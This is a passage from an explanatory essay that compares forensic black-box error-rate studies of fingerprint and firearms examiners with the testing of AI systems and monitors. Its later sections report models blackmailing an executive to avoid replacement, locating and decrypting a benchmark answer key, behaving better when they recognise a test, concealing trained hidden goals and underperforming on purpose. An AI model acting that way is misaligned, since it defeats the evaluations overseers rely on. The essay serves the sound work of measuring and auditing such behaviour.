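The next large study seemed to show a false positive rate about 25 times as high. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested 109 examiners on 80 latent prints. (ACE-V stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification, the usual sequence in fingerprint work.) Examiners compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people, which is closer to ordinary casework than comparing it with one finger. The examiners made 42 false identifications.

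PCAST reported 42 errors in 995 conclusive examinations in the study by Pacheco and colleagues, an error rate of 1 in 24 with an upper bound of 1 in 18. In 35 of the 42, the examiner had named the right person but the wrong finger. Pacheco and colleagues suspected that many of the errors were clerical but could not be sure. PCAST counted them anyway, because researchers who are allowed to drop errors after seeing the results can explain away almost anything.

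The law professor Brandon Garrett cited an error rate of 1 in 18 for fingerprint comparisons in the *Washington Post*, and the fingerprint researcher Christophe Champod called the figure ridiculous. *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016) supports Champod's criticism, partly because 1 in 18 is the upper bound from the weaker of two studies, not an estimate of the usual rate.

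Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, found a more basic problem with the error rate. In 39 of the 42 errors, the person who had left the print was among the three people being compared, but the calculation left out more than 3,000 other decisions that examiners had made in the same situation. It therefore divided errors that were mostly from one group of cases by a total drawn mainly from another.

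The same answers give very different rates, depending on which errors and decisions are counted:

| Errors counted | Conclusive decisions counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 995: true source absent, plus the errors made when it was present | 4.2% |
| All 42 | 3,687: all conclusive decisions | 1.1% |
| 7 that named the wrong person | 960: the 995 above, minus the 35 wrong-finger errors | 0.7% |
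| 3 made when the true source was absent | 956: true source absent | 0.3% |

The last row is the closest to the FBI's measure, because it includes only cases in which every identification must be false. With three errors, its upper bound is about 1 in 123, so the Miami-Dade result is compatible with the FBI's. But it is not especially reassuring, because the Miami-Dade team did not search a large database for look-alikes, so the wrong people should have been easier to exclude. The row also omits four cases in which examiners picked an innocent person even though they had the true source's prints. An overseer who is given only "4.2%" or "0.3%" cannot tell any of this, and needs the counts behind the percentage.

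### The study published in 2025

By 2021 the FBI's fingerprint database had grown from 58 million people to about 128 million, and its search software had improved. A search was therefore more likely to find the right person, but the wrong candidates it returned could also look more like the latent print. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners were now making more false identifications.

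Hicklin et al. (2025) assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, made up of 20 same-source pairs and 80 different-source pairs. Participants did not know these proportions, and some did not finish (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). The researchers planned to avoid the ambiguity over clerical errors that arose in the Miami-Dade study. Under their draft instructions, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, participants would see one pair at a time, retype its number, and confirm their answers before submitting them.

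The examiners gave 14,224 responses:

| Answer | Same source (2,830 responses) | Different sources (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. The 0.2% rate is a share of all responses, including those in which the examiner judged a print useless. Among conclusive answers, the rate is about 0.3%, compared with 0.17% in 2011, but one examiner accounts for much of the 0.3%.

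A false positive rate of 0.2% in 11,394 responses means roughly 23 false identifications, and one participant made most of them. If that person answered about 80 different-source pairs, as was typical, their own false positive rate was above 10%. The other 155 examiners together had a rate of about 0.1% or less. The average understates the unreliable examiner's error rate and overstates the rest of the group's, so a defendant would want to know which kind of examiner had handled their case.

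Most individual examiners' false positive rates are too uncertain to answer that question. Participants in the 2011 study each judged an average of 33 pairs of prints from different sources. An examiner who made no false identifications in 33 such comparisons could still have a true rate of nearly 9%.

### How often an identification is right

As with hair comparison, the false positive rate alone does not show how often an identification is right, because that also depends on how likely it was, before the comparison, that the suspect was the source.

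In the 2025 study, an identification was 313 times as likely (62.6% ÷ 0.2%) when the prints came from the same source as when they came from different sources. The odds that an identified person is the source are therefore 313 times the odds before the comparison.

Suppose investigators have 1,000 candidates, exactly one of whom left the print, and no other evidence to separate them. The odds for any one candidate are 1 to 999. An identification raises them to 313 to 999, a probability of 313 ÷ (313 + 999), or about 24%. If an examiner compared all 1,000, we would expect 0.626 correct identifications and 999 × 0.002, or about 2, false ones, which gives the same 24%.

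| Chance that the candidate is the source before the comparison | Chance after an identification |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

The 24% is approximate because the published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, which would put the answer between about 20% and 29%. The example also assumes that all 999 wrong candidates resemble the latent print as closely as the study's different-source pairs did. Examiners would probably exclude 999 randomly chosen people more reliably. In an Australian experiment that PCAST describes, experts made three errors on 444 pairs of similar prints from different people and none on 444 pairs of randomly chosen ones.

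The share of identifications that were correct in a study does not carry over to casework. In the 2011 study, 99.8% of identifications were correct, but about two-thirds of the pairs that examiners saw came from the same source. A police laboratory that mostly works through lists of candidates from database searches will see a far smaller share of same-source pairs, so more of its identifications will be wrong, as a proportion of the total.

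### Accurate examiners without a standard method

PCAST concluded in 2016 that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, though with a higher false positive rate than many jurors would expect. It relied on the FBI and Miami-Dade studies, the only two it considered properly designed. Only one such study had tested firearms examiners, who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns, and its estimated error rate was 1 in 66. PCAST found that their method fell short of foundational validity because no second study had reproduced the result.

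Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate but reject the conclusion that their method is valid. They argue that only a defined procedure that other people can follow and test can be valid. ACE-V specifies the order of the steps, but not how many features must agree, or of what kind, before an examiner may declare an identification. An error rate from a black-box study therefore reflects a mixture of personal methods, and nobody can tell which of them produced the good results.

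Evidence on individual differences supports their description. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) traced part of the disagreement among examiners to unspoken personal thresholds for reaching a decision. In the 2011 study, some examiners reached a definite conclusion on 15% of same-source pairs and others on as many as 64%, although part of that difference was due to chance in which pairs they received. An expert group quoted by PCAST found that some examiners look for a fixed number of matching features, such as eight or twelve, while others set no number.

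Quigley-McBride and Blackall contrast this with eyewitness identification. About a third of real witnesses who view a police line-up pick someone the police know is innocent, so witnesses are much less accurate than fingerprint examiners. But decades of experiments by many research groups have shown police how the choice of line-up members, the instructions and the officer in charge affect the result. By contrast, much of the research on fingerprint error rates comes from a single partnership between Noblis and the FBI.

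A defender of PCAST could reply that courts do use a definable method, because they ask a trained, practising examiner. Black-box studies test that method, and a jury can use the resulting error rate without knowing how the examiner reaches a decision. This reply works reasonably well for the profession as a whole but badly for a particular case, because the examiner may resemble the participant who made most of the errors in 2025, and the court has no detailed procedure to check their work against. The objection therefore weakens the case for validity as applied more than it weakens the evidence that examiners are usually right. A tested decision rule would strengthen both.

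### One model as one examiner

An AI developer can run 3,000 trials for much less money than the FBI could, and would spend most of it finding or creating cases with known answers. But the results mean something different, because the developer is usually testing a single model.

The fingerprint studies tested many examiners, so they provided a lot of information about the group but little about each member. Testing one AI model on thousands of cases can measure that model's error rate precisely, but it provides almost no information about other models. Running 1,000 copies of the model does not change this, because the copies have the same parameters and tend to fail on the same cases. If a human examiner has a false positive rate above 10%, the harm is limited to the cases that person handles, whereas the same weakness in a widely used AI monitor exposes every organisation that relies on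 it.

The cases also have to be different enough from each other. A developer might take 100 transcripts, reword each one 30 times, and report 3,000 correct answers. If the model's success on one wording almost guarantees success on the other 29, this is really a test of 100 cases, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

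where n is the number of answers, m is the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 194 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a bound of only about 1 in 65.

AI testers also have to decide which answers to count. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines a model that graded 210 written responses by checking whether each contained certain elements. Software could not read the model's verdicts on 30 of the responses. The model was wrong about 4.72% of the elements in the other 180. Counting every unreadable verdict as an error raises the error rate to 18.3%. An overseer who plans to run the system automatically needs both numbers, because an unreadable verdict leaves a response ungraded.

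AI could meet Quigley-McBride and Blackall's standard better than fingerprint examination does in one respect. A developer can save a model's parameters, instructions and settings and then deploy exactly the system that passed the test, which no laboratory can do with a human examiner. If somebody later rewrites the instructions or connects the model to new tools, the procedure in use is no longer the one that was tested.

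A new version of a model should be treated like a new examiner, even if it keeps the same name. Its predecessor's score may be a reason to expect good results, as a laboratory's reputation is for a new employee, but it does not measure the new model's performance. Replacing a model can also make figures hard to compare over time. If Anthropic used a newer Claude model to rate how much of its research AI "leads", a rise in the percentage could come from a change in the work or from the newer model giving higher ratings for the same work. The company could separate the two by having both models rate the same tasks.

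## How a test can understate error

In 2016, PCAST found only one properly designed black-box study of firearms examiners. Researchers have since run several more, and participants have rarely matched a bullet to the wrong gun. Several statisticians accept the count of wrong matches but still reject the resulting error rates, arguing that the studies' design and scoring could hide other errors. Developers can make the same mistakes when they test AI systems.

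Firearms examiners rely on the marks a gun leaves on its ammunition. The barrel scratches the bullet, and the firing pin dents the cartridge case. An examiner first checks features all guns of one model share, such as the number and width of the grooves in the barrel. If these agree, the examiner compares finer marks under a microscope, then reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, as a fingerprint examiner does.

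### Two large studies

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre. In it, 173 volunteers from 41 American states made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Each time, they compared one item of unknown origin with two from a known gun. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the unknown item came from a different gun. The researchers made the task difficult by using guns of the same model, many manufactured one after another, and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly.

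The estimated false positive rate for different-gun comparisons was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. Examiners wrongly excluded the right gun in 2.87% of same-gun comparisons for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. About 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, and a similar share made none with cartridge cases. Six examiners made almost 30% of all errors.

NIST and Noblis tested 49 examiners on 3,156 bullet comparisons, some involving damaged bullets and fragments like those police recover. A working group of examiners and researchers reviewed the results in NIST's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) and warned against quoting any single overall error rate from the study, because that rate would depend on the guns, ammunition and damage the researchers happened to include.

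### Counting undecided answers

Examiners in the FBI-Ames study left many comparisons undecided. When bullets came from different guns, they made 20 identifications and 961 exclusions, and gave 1,861 inconclusive answers. When cartridge cases came from different guns, they made 26 identifications and 1,375 exclusions, and gave 1,434 inconclusive answers.

A simpler example shows how much this matters. Suppose examiners see 1,000 pairs from different guns, call 10 of them matches, exclude 490 and leave 500 undecided. Their false positive rate could be 1%, 2% or 51%:

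| Treatment of undecided answers | Example | FBI-Ames bullets | FBI-Ames cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them, but not as errors | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Leave them out | 10 ÷ 500 = 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Count them as errors | 510 ÷ 1,000 = 51% | 66% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues defend the 1% method. Fired bullets often carry too few marks to support a conclusion, and an examiner who says so has made no claim about the source that could be false. The method also suits a juror who hears that an examiner declared a match, because it shows how much more often examiners declare a match when the bullets came from the same gun than when they did not. In the FBI-Ames study, examiners declared a match for 76.6% of same-gun bullet pairs and 0.70% of different-gun pairs, or about 109 times as often. The drawback is that an examiner who called every pair inconclusive would have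 a perfect score.

The 2% method, which PCAST used for fingerprints, measures how often examiners are wrong about different-source pairs when they reach a conclusion. But examiners can lower their measured error rate by calling the hard pairs inconclusive. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues point out in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it inappropriate to discard unclear results when evaluating a medical test.

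The FDA recommends calculating error rates twice, counting every unclear result first as a positive and then as a negative. In the example, this gives a range from 1% to 51%. Cuellar and colleagues did the same for the FBI-Ames cartridge cases and got 0.92% and 51.4%. The higher figure is a worst case, since examiners who had to choose would probably exclude many of the undecided pairs. Even if they tossed a coin for each of the 500 undecided pairs in the example, the rate would be 26%. But 51% is also the share of pairs in which the examination failed to clear a gun that had not fired the shot, which matters to an innocent owner.

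An inconclusive answer can also be evidence that the bullets came from different guns. Examiners in the FBI-Ames study gave one for 65% of comparisons involving different guns but only 20% of those involving the same gun. The answer was therefore about three times as likely when the guns differed, although a jury might reasonably take "inconclusive" to favour neither side. Some laboratories do not let examiners exclude a gun on fine marks alone, which explains some of the difference. Habit may explain more, since 18 of the 49 examiners in the NIST-Noblis study never excluded a gun of the same make and model, even though their employers allowed it.

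Examiners can make mistakes when they feel they have to decide, as a 2023 proficiency test showed. The testing company sent participants three bullets from a suspect's gun and four "crime scene" bullets, none of which came from that gun. According to the *Report of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners* (2024), 61 of 280 participants wrongly matched at least one of the four to the gun. One had spent 32 hours on the bullets and planned to answer "inconclusive", but then interpreted a change in the laboratory's quality manual as requiring a definite answer. Others had assumed that a match must be present. The association (AFTE) found no single cause for the errors. Still, these accounts support both the examiners' claim that being free to answer "inconclusive" prevents mistakes and the critics' claim that many of the mistakes would occur on the pairs examiners leave undecided.

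### Volunteers and missing answers

People who volunteer for a test may be better at the task than those who do not. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that every black-box study they knew of had relied on volunteers. They also criticised the FBI-Ames study for accepting only AFTE members who worked in accredited public laboratories. When they checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts from court records, only 38% were both AFTE members and public employees. Monson and colleagues, however, report that AFTE membership was not required and that 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories.

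Monson and colleagues also argue that there is no evidence that volunteers outperform other examiners, and that participants worked without the second reviews that catch some errors in casework. But the 2023 proficiency test suggests that accuracy can vary widely between groups. Of 191 participants whose results went to one of two accrediting bodies, 8.4% made a false identification, compared with 64% of the 50 whose accreditation the testing company could not establish. AFTE cautions against turning these results into an error rate for the profession, and the company could not tell whether everyone in the second group was a practising examiner.

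Participants also leave comparisons unfinished. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that FBI-Ames examiners did not return at least 17.9% of the different-gun bullet comparisons in the part of the study that measured accuracy. Leaving these out does no harm if examiners would have been equally accurate on them, but they may have skipped the hardest. If m is the share of answers missing, e the error rate on the answers received and x the error rate that the missing answers would have had, then

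full error rate = (1 − m) × e + m × x

Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which examiners tended to skip comparisons they would have got wrong. The simulated results looked like the FBI's, with an observed false positive rate of 0.7%, but the rate was 3.6% when the missing answers were included. By the formula, the missing answers would need an error rate of about 17%, roughly 24 times that of the observed answers.

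The simulation was meant as an illustration, and data that the FBI released later did not fit it. Every examiner who made a false identification had returned all the assigned comparisons. Monson and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who withdrew and those who stayed. These findings make an error rate as high as 3.6% less plausible, although nobody can score the missing answers.

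In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023), a separate analysis of palm-print examiners, Khan and Carriquiry tried to estimate the missing errors. Their model gives each examiner an individual error rate, drawn from a shared distribution. It also estimates the probability that examiners respond to an item they would get right and to one they would get wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the estimated false positive rate is 0.5%, close to the published 0.4%. If they differ, the estimate rises to 8.4%, or 28.4% when inconclusive answers also count as missing.

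The higher estimates depend on the model's result that examiners almost never responded to items they would have got wrong. The data were not sufficient to test this, because nearly half the answers were missing, and the researchers had to fix several of the model's parameters before they could fit it. The 8.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often palm-print examiners err, but it shows that the published 0.4% depends heavily on an assumption about missing answers that the original researchers had not tested.

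### The mix of guns and bullets

A study's error rate also depends on how many easy comparisons it includes. Examiners in the NIST-Noblis study almost always excluded bullets of different calibres, and all their false identifications involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves. Suppose examiners wrongly match 4% of these look-alike pairs and never match bullets of different calibres. The same examiners would have a false positive rate of 1% on a test with 25% look-alikes and 3% on a test with 75%.

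Monson and colleagues suggest that the error rates in the FBI-Ames study may be an upper bound for casework, because every comparison involved guns of the same make and model. That is reasonable for easy pairs, but the study did not include the damaged bullets that make some casework harder. Cuellar and colleagues found no black-box study that reported using damaged or corroded guns.

Cuellar and colleagues also argue that the studies of firearms examiners used too few guns. The FBI-Ames cartridge cases came from 37 guns, and the share of different-gun comparisons that examiners correctly excluded ranged from 26% to 86%, depending on which of the 27 Beretta pistols was involved. Thousands of comparisons with 37 guns provide less information than the same number with thousands of guns, much as rewording one AI test case does not create new cases. The published 95% confidence interval for the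 false positive rate ran from 0.55% to 1.57%. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for differences between guns, the upper limit rose to at least 18%. Monson and colleagues, who calculated the published interval, acknowledge that it leaves out these differences, but they think differences between examiners matter more, and their method allows for those.

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and concluded that examiners' error rates are unknown and that examiners' conclusions about fine marks have no scientific basis. The second claim seems too strong. Examiners who attributed 77% of same-gun bullet pairs to one gun, but fewer than 1% of different-gun pairs, clearly could often tell the two kinds of pair apart. The review's objections do more to weaken the claim that examiners make false identifications less than 1% of the time in real cases.

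### Blind tests in Houston

All these studies were open tests, in which participants knew that researchers would score their answers. In a blind test, the samples are presented as ordinary work. Monson and colleagues considered blind testing impractical on a national scale, because test samples could get mixed up with real evidence and federal rules require researchers to obtain participants' consent. A laboratory can more easily run blind tests on its own staff as part of quality control, and the Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this in 2015.

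Over two years, its quality division inserted 376 fingerprints into 144 fake cases. Examiners searched a database for each usable print and decided whether any of the candidates matched. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, a summary from a federally funded research centre, reports that the examiners made no false identifications but wrongly concluded that 41% of the prints had no match in the database. The search had returned the right person in only two of these misses.

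The examiners were therefore accurate when the search worked, but the search often failed. Most black-box studies cannot reveal this problem, because researchers choose the prints and hand them to the examiner in pairs. An AI system that summarises research could fail in the same way. It might correctly describe every paper it finds and still mislead readers because its search missed papers with conflicting findings.

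The laboratory ran similar tests on its firearms examiners, who knew that any case might be fake. An examiner who spotted a test earned a gift card, and one who wrongly suspected a real case owed the director a dollar. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes an examiner who recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for a supposedly recent crime. Three of the 11 examiners recognised tests. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and the laboratory's staff, reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew a case was a test.

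This suggests that examiners are more cautious in open tests than at work, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a few examiners in one laboratory, and the tests they recognised may have been harder to judge than the others. Two firearms researchers told Undark that they doubted the analysis, and the journal that published the paper has begun investigating concerns about it.

Scurich also points out that examiners report about 20% of their casework as inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in some studies. The mix of cases could explain part of that gap. Examiners in the FBI-Ames study called only 20% to 24% of same-gun comparisons inconclusive. A laboratory that mostly handled same-gun comparisons could therefore report about 20% of its cases as inconclusive even if its examiners were as cautious at work as in a test.

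If examiners do lower their standards at work, false identifications could rise sharply. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, modelled this with data from the 2011 fingerprint study. The model assumes that an examiner perceives some degree of similarity between two prints and declares an identification if it exceeds a threshold. Similarity varies from pair to pair, following a bell curve for prints from different people and a higher, overlapping one for prints from the same person. If c is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average for different people, then

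false positive rate = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(c) is the share of a bell curve that lies below c. Examiners in the study behaved as though their threshold was 2.97, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.15%. Lowering it to 2 raises the rate to about 2.3%. An identification would then be only about 39 times as likely when the prints came from the same person as when they did not, compared with about 500 times before. Firearms evidence may follow different curves, but an open test would understate false identifications in any field where examiners demand more similarity in tests than at work.

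### When an AI system declines to answer

Firearms studies can reward examiners for leaving hard comparisons undecided. Many AI benchmarks instead reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore scores higher, on average, by guessing. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to favour those that guess.

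OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini would be the safer choice for an overseer who cannot check the answers, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

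Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and penalising errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The overseer still has to choose t. An AI monitor that passes uncertain cases to a person can afford a high value if there are enough people to review those cases. If nobody reads them, declining lets a problem through just as a wrong answer would.

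### Test questions seen in training

Houston's laboratory seldom uses guns from its own reference collection in blind tests, because examiners may recognise them. AI developers face the same problem on a much larger scale, because models learn from huge amounts of internet text that may include test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by reproducing those answers, and the score will overstate how well it handles new problems.

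In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix faults in real, public software. They gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time, but at most 53% of the time for comparable software outside the benchmark. Some of the difference could reflect familiarity with well-known software rather than memorization of the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its official solutions from memory.

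Models with internet access can also find answers during the test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on two of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test that requires difficult web searches. After long unsuccessful searches, the model guessed that it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answer key. This made little difference to its overall score, but it shows that encrypting the answers may not be enough to protect a test.

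New, private questions are the best way to keep memorised answers from inflating a model's score. For many AI reports, an overseer can write questions about unpublished data or about events after the model's training ended. The questions stop being private once a developer publishes them or sends them to a model through someone else's servers. A much lower score on the new questions than on the old ones suggests that the model had memorised some of the old ones, as long as the new ones are no harder.

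### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that a question is part of a test without having seen it before. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

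Recognition matters most if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. As with the Houston examiners, this comparison does not prove that recognition caused the difference, because something else in a run could have affected both the model's belief and its behaviour.

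Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provided stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They edited the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. The model was less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information from its user, when the reasoning included a remark that the situation was a test, and more likely to do so when they removed such remarks. By February 2026, this problem had led Apollo to decline to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its behaviour without substantial further work.

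Disguised tests can still work on models that behave better when they recognise a test, if the disguise succeeds often enough. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it does not recognise as tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 10% = 2%, a fifth of the true rate. An overseer who knew the 80% figure could correct for this, but the figure may be unknown because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output.

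A developer could adapt Houston's gift cards and dollar fines to measure how well its tests are disguised as real tasks. It can mix the two and reward the model for telling them apart. If the model flags real tasks as often as tests, the disguise is probably good. This result is reassuring only if the model is trying, since it could deliberately do badly to protect its ability to spot tests.

A test is hardest to recognise when it is made from real work. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), for example, OpenAI researchers took past conversations with users, had a new model write the next reply, and examined what it did. Researchers often do not know the correct answers to users' questions, so this method is better at finding bad behaviour than at measuring accuracy. It also cannot cover dangerous situations that have never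 occurred.

Recognising a test does less harm when the overseer wants to know what a model can do, rather than what it chooses to do. A model asked whether a gene affects a disease does not learn the answer by realising that the question is a test. But it may guess what kind of answer the tester expects, as some firearms examiners did when they assumed that a match must be present. If every test of an AI investigator involves a model with a hidden goal, the investigator can score well by always reporting one. The tests therefore need to include enough models without a hidden goal to measure how often the investigator wrongly reports one.

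## Testing AI reports against answers the experimenters know

The FBI's researchers knew who had left each fingerprint because they had collected the prints themselves. AI researchers can also arrange to know the answers when they test reports that nobody could normally check. In a planted-answer test, they create the fact, for example by training a hidden goal into a model, and then see whether a person or another AI system can find it. They can also use real questions that somebody has since answered by other means, such as medical cases in which doctors eventually reached a diagnosis. Researchers can plant as many facts as their resources allow, but a planted fact may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

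### A goal hidden from four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the models that predict human ratings during RLHF. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included higher ratings for recipes with chocolate and lower ratings for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

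In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and that three found the hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that access to the training data, which included the invented study, was crucial to success at this task in earlier work. But an outside auditor may receive only the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later experiment in which auditors who could only prompt models and read their output could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

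The experiment showed that people can find a hidden goal, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four attempts also concerned the same goal in the same model. Because that model did have a hidden goal, the experiment could not measure how often a team would report one in a model that had none.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which can repeat an investigation as often as necessary. They built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

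The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They used a weaker method for half the models and a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions for the rest.

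The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten predictions about the planted behaviour, and another language model counted the run as a success if any prediction was right. Each tool was tested in 16 runs on each target, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
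|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many forced openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated audit called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

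The three best tools all used a helper model to produce a wide range of prompts. Having the target write the user's side of a conversation worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how it treated people from different companies.

These success rates depend heavily on allowing the auditor ten guesses. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without looking at the model and be right 71% of the time. The auditor had many more possibilities to consider, but an overseer could not act on its ten predictions as if they were a single accusation. If they describe ten different behaviours, at least nine do not match the planted one, and these misses do not lower the score. Some could still be true of the model, because the researchers did not remove quirks that the original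 model already had.

AuditBench also cannot provide a false positive rate, because all 56 models have something to find. The bottom row of the table suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. When researchers steered models' activity towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor wrongly flags fewer than 1% of models with nothing to find, researchers would need to test about 300 such models without a single false alarm. These models should also have gone through a similar amount of harmless extra training. Otherwise the auditor could succeed by noticing that somebody had altered a model, without finding out what the alteration did.

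The 896 runs are equivalent to far fewer independent trials, because results for the same behaviour are clearly correlated. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If the correlation between runs on the same behaviour were 0.5, the formula for repeated test cases would give 896 ÷ (1 + 63 × 0.5), or about 28 independent trials. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the auditor finds these 14 behaviours, but little evidence of how often it would find others.

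AuditBench does better on range of difficulty. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On that group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easiest group would have thought several of them useful.

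Most of the researchers belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the auditor was an Anthropic model. But they based the targets on Meta's Llama 3.3. They also released all the models and the auditor, so other groups can repeat the experiment or add innocent models, and the bite-mark profession never gave its critics a comparable opportunity.

### Asking a model what it notices

An overseer might prefer to ask a model directly about its internal state. But models have learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so a model could give a convincing description that has no connection to what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such a connection by planting a "thought" in a model and asking whether it noticed one. Lindsey works for Anthropic, which made the models.

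As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

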